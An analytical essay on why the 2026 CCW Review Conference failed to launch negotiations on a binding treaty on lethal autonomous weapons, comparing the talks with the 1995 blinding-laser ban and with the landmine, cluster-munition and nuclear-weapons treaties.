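Reports on the subject often treat every armed drone as an autonomous weapon. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) begins with the growing use of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. It cites drone attacks that reportedly killed at least 19 people, ten of them children, over one weekend in Sudan, and strikes that cut off heat to some 80,000 households and businesses in Ukraine. But nothing in these accounts shows that a machine chose the targets, and a person flying a drone by remote control can select every target.

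AI-assisted targeting is closer to autonomy. Journalists have reported that Israeli forces in Gaza used software to suggest people and buildings to attack, and that officers decided whether to approve each strike. If an officer has only seconds to check a suggestion, the approval may mean little. Still, a person authorises the attack, and the weapon used may be an ordinary guided bomb.

In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can finish an attack after jamming breaks the link to the pilot. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, and software steers the drone for the final approach. This is an autonomous function in combat, but the GGE's characterization would exclude it from LAWS because a person chose the specific target.

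Confirmed cases of a weapon both choosing and attacking a target without human intervention are much harder to find. The most cited case is from Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces there had used weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, that their makers had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected and killed anyone by itself. The Express Tribune's report that countries already use autonomous weapons may not describe such a case either, since a force can own such a weapon and still have a person pick each target.

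Investigators can rarely tell from wreckage whether a drone attacked autonomously, because the same drone may be able to fly under remote control or on its own. They would need its software logs or the orders its crew received, and armed forces seldom release either. Autonomous attacks may therefore be more common in 2025 and 2026 than the confirmed cases suggest.

The military pressure towards autonomy is easier to observe. Jamming makes remote control unreliable, and one pilot can control only a limited number of drones. Deen quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that drones are the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation and caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. A non-binding resolution can do little against that pressure. It may still have led some government to decide against a purchase or keep a human operator in charge, but governments rarely announce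 decisions not to buy a weapon.

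## Why was there no treaty by 2026, when blinding lasers were banned in 1995?

The talks produced no treaty by 2026 mainly because the United States and Russia see far more military value in autonomous weapons than they saw in blinding lasers, and under the CCW's consensus rule either can stop a negotiation. In November 2026 the Review Conference gave the GGE two more years to write an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

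### What was the 2026 deadline for?

Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty to be finished, not just under negotiation, by 2026. In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief of July 2023, he recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument". That October he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, called on governments to open negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". Press reports differ on the deadline. The Associated Press story that ABC News published mentions both his hope for a binding deal in 2026 and a "2026 deadline for launching negotiations".

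As the deadline approached, Guterres asked for less. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC again appealed for binding rules, warning about "crossing a moral red line", as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In his video message to the Review Conference, Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating an instrument, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). By then nobody could have met the original deadline, because even the fastest plan before the conference would have produced only a draft, in late 2027.

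### What did states propose?

That plan came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027, and a draft protocol in time for that year's annual meeting (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. His reports give the most detailed account of the drafting, but he judges it as a supporter of a treaty.

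On 23 October, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower version. It provided for fifteen days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the working paper of 4 November in which the United States set out its alternative. The United States wanted a non-binding instrument, which states could apply at once, without parliamentary ratification, and revise as technology changed. It argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed giving the GGE until the end of 2029 to produce a first version and until 2031 to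 report to the next Review Conference. The seven states replied in their own paper that negotiators should settle the remaining issues instead of discussing them again.

Russia also preferred discussions and voluntary guidelines. Britain had argued for years that existing law was enough if states applied it properly. France and Germany had supported a two-part approach since 2022, which would outlaw weapons operating entirely outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. But both wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, where Russia and the United States have a veto.

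### Five days in Geneva

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over who could speak. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats had expected Russia to object to observers taking the floor, above all the European Union. Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they kept negotiating the mandate in private.

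Peru's proposal won the backing of a clear majority early in the week. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed. One suggested replacement for "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", the phrase from the GGE's 2023 mandate, which would have left the group's task roughly unchanged.

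On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few in the room seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Overnight, treaty supporters gave up the protocol in stages. At about 2 a.m. they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", wording that no longer committed states to a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

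Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that the United States had also opposed a mandate for a binding ban. But in accounts of the last hours, Russia is the only holdout. The United States may have been willing to accept the 2 a.m. text because that text already left the instrument's legal status open.

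### What did the conference decide?

According to 日本時事新聞, the final document instructs the GGE to write an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify how IHL applies to LAWS and how states should put those requirements into practice. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying (writing down existing rules in one text) or developing further. Its report, due at the parties' annual meeting in 2028, must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

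The group will meet for ten days a year, as the United States had proposed, starting on 1 March 2027. The 2028 deadline matches the one Peru had proposed. The parties endorsed the set of elements from September and added one full-time post to the CCW Implementation Support Unit.

The new mandate goes further than the old one, under which the GGE could only list what an instrument might contain. The mandate's verb may matter less than one would expect from the long argument over it. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. But that mandate named a convention from the start. In the GGE, a single state can prevent the group from recommending a protocol in 2028, and another objection at the annual meeting can stop the parties from adopting one.

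The parties adopted a final document containing their decisions, but not a complete declaration. They dropped the preamble because they could not agree on it, and they never formally reviewed how the convention and its protocols were working. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that the conference had adopted a final declaration, but that article appeared on Friday afternoon, about twelve hours before the conference ended.

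Reactions to the mandate depended on what it was compared with. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, called it a significant step forward, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the mandate "an empty agreement" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

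### How many states want a treaty?

Coverage of the talks cites three figures for support, which do not all measure the same thing. In September 2025, 42 states accepted the GGE's draft as a basis for negotiating. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 that did.

The third figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the Review Conference. It counts states that favour a binding instrument, regardless of which text they would use as a starting point. A government could be among the 98 and still consider the GGE's draft too weak to use, so the three figures do not show that support grew from 42 to 98 states in fourteen months.

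By a wider count, 130 countries favour a new treaty, according to Løvold. The CCW has only 128 parties, and several of them oppose a treaty, so the 130 must include countries outside the convention. A treaty outside the CCW would probably need governments to join even though the United States and Russia refused to sign, and none of the figures shows how many would.

### How did states ban blinding lasers?

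By the 1980s armies commonly used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, so even a fairly weak beam can burn the retina and cause permanent blindness. Sweden and Switzerland argued at an international Red Cross conference in 1986 that weapons intended to blind people caused unnecessary suffering, but other governments wanted more evidence.

Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists, military officers and lawyers to gather evidence on blinding lasers. The experts found that a portable laser could blind soldiers at long range, that doctors had no effective treatment for the injury, and that blindness was more disabling than most other battlefield wounds. These findings gave diplomats a specific harm to discuss and a legal argument that did not depend on predicting how the technology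 would develop. Sweden then proposed a protocol during the preparations for the CCW's first Review Conference.

The United States at first resisted a ban. It was developing several laser systems, including one that soldiers could mount on a rifle, and officials worried that a ban would also threaten useful lasers. Human Rights Watch publicised these programmes in 1995, and members of Congress and veterans' groups joined the criticism. On 1 September 1995 the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that US forces would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and that the United States would support negotiations. The conference opened in Vienna that month and adopted Protocol IV on 13 October. China joined the consensus even though one of its state companies had been advertising a laser for damaging soldiers' eyes.

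States agreed on the protocol quickly largely because it prohibits so little. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, either as their only combat function or as one of several. The loss of sight must be irreversible and severe, with visual acuity below 20/200 using both eyes. A person with sight that poor has to stand closer than 20 feet to read what someone with normal sight can read from 200.

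The 1995 ban still allows states to make and stockpile blinding lasers. States may also use rangefinders, lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and lasers that attack optical equipment, even if these blind someone by accident, as long as the states take feasible precautions to prevent it. The ban protects only the naked eye and eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses, so it doesn't cover a laser designed solely to blind soldiers looking through binoculars. The ICRC and several governments had wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding with any laser, but they settled for a ban on a type of weapon.

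### Why did the same approach fail for autonomous weapons?

The consensus rule, which campaigners usually blame for the lack of a treaty, blocked the negotiating mandate in November 2026, when Peru's proposal would have passed in a vote. But states banned blinding lasers under the same rule, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

Landmines, negotiated at the same Vienna conference, offer an even closer comparison. The delegations agreed on lasers in three weeks but failed to agree on landmines, suspended the session, and adopted only modest restrictions in May 1996. The countries and the rule were the same for both weapons, but many armies had millions of mines in storage and plans that relied on them, whereas hardly any had blinding lasers. The outcome seems to depend more on what states would lose by agreeing than on their power to refuse.

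On that measure, autonomous weapons are much closer to landmines than to blinding lasers, because jamming already pushes armies towards autonomy. A blinding laser offered little that a rifle didn't, and other armies could use cheap ones against American soldiers. Perry could give up the weapon and keep every rangefinder and bomb-guiding laser. No concession on autonomy would be as easy, because the same software may guide a drone through jamming, choose its target and time its attack.

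The difficulty of defining LAWS is a weaker explanation. Protocol IV describes an injury that a doctor can measure, while the same munition may or may not count as a LAWS depending on its instructions. This slowed the talks, but the GGE adopted a characterization by consensus in September 2026, and two months later Russia objected to negotiating at all.

Governments have also settled difficult definitions while negotiating a treaty. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives called submunitions, exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. Several European armies kept anti-tank shells that meet these conditions. The shells' submunitions search for a vehicle as they fall and fire at it without further human input.

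Disagreement over what to prohibit was the larger problem. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC told the Review Conference that the GGE's adopted report had left out a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, despite wide support for it. When the parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, they already knew which few weapons they were giving up.

Worse relations between the major powers probably contributed too. In 1995 the Cold War had recently ended, and Russia had little reason to obstruct a minor protocol. By 2026 it was fighting in Ukraine and blocking agendas at meetings on other subjects, so it is hard to tell how much of its resistance to a treaty came from the value it places on autonomous weapons. The American position is better evidence of how much that value mattered, because the United States accepted the procedures and opposed a treaty on its merits.

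### Would a treaty without the major powers be worth having?

States have concluded three weapons bans outside forums that require consensus. After consensus talks failed to ban landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and they finished it within a year. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions. For nuclear weapons, the General Assembly voted to hold a conference in New York, and the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1.

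| Weapon | Forum | Result | Military powers | Withdrawals since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | CCW | Ban on use and transfer, 1995 | United States, Russia and China joined | None |
| Antipersonnel mines | Talks led by Canada | Full ban, 1997 | All three stayed out | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| Cluster munitions | Talks led by Norway | Full ban, 2008 | All three stayed out | Lithuania |
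| Nuclear weapons | UN conference | Full ban, 2017 | All nuclear-armed states stayed out | None |
| Autonomous weapons | CCW | No treaty; talks until 2028 | United States and Russia oppose binding rules | Not applicable |

The three later treaties ban far more than Protocol IV, including production and possession, but they do not bind the states with the largest arsenals. Japan's government argued against this kind of treaty in its 2024 submission to the UN, calling for effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and for the participation of states with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 adds that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not these neighbours.

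Recent withdrawals support that concern. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. By February 2026 five countries, all on or near Russia's border, had left the landmine treaty because they believed they might need mines against an invasion. Ukraine, which could not withdraw during a war, announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for suspension. Four of the five countries that left had also abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. A treaty on those weapons would probably face the same pressure from the start.

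Supporters reply that a ban can influence countries that never join it. The United States stayed outside the landmine treaty but used almost no antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty's parties destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and most of the world's producers stopped making them. National policy alone is less stable than a treaty. The United States tightened its rules on mines in 2014, relaxed them in 2020 and tightened them again in 2022. Even so, it sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, which suggests that it showed less restraint when the weapons seemed more useful.

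That record only partly justifies a treaty on autonomous weapons, because compliance would be harder to check. Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them. A permitted drone may look identical to a banned one, and a software update could turn one into the other. A treaty could still stop its members from buying or exporting certain systems and give their lawyers and engineers a firmer reason to refuse them, but it would do less to restrain an army at war.

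After the Review Conference, the Future of Life Institute urged frustrated governments to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard". If all 98 states that supported a binding instrument voted in the General Assembly for a negotiating conference, they would be a bare majority of its 193 members. France and Germany would then have to choose between joining a treaty without the United States and Russia and waiting in Geneva for one that includes both powers.
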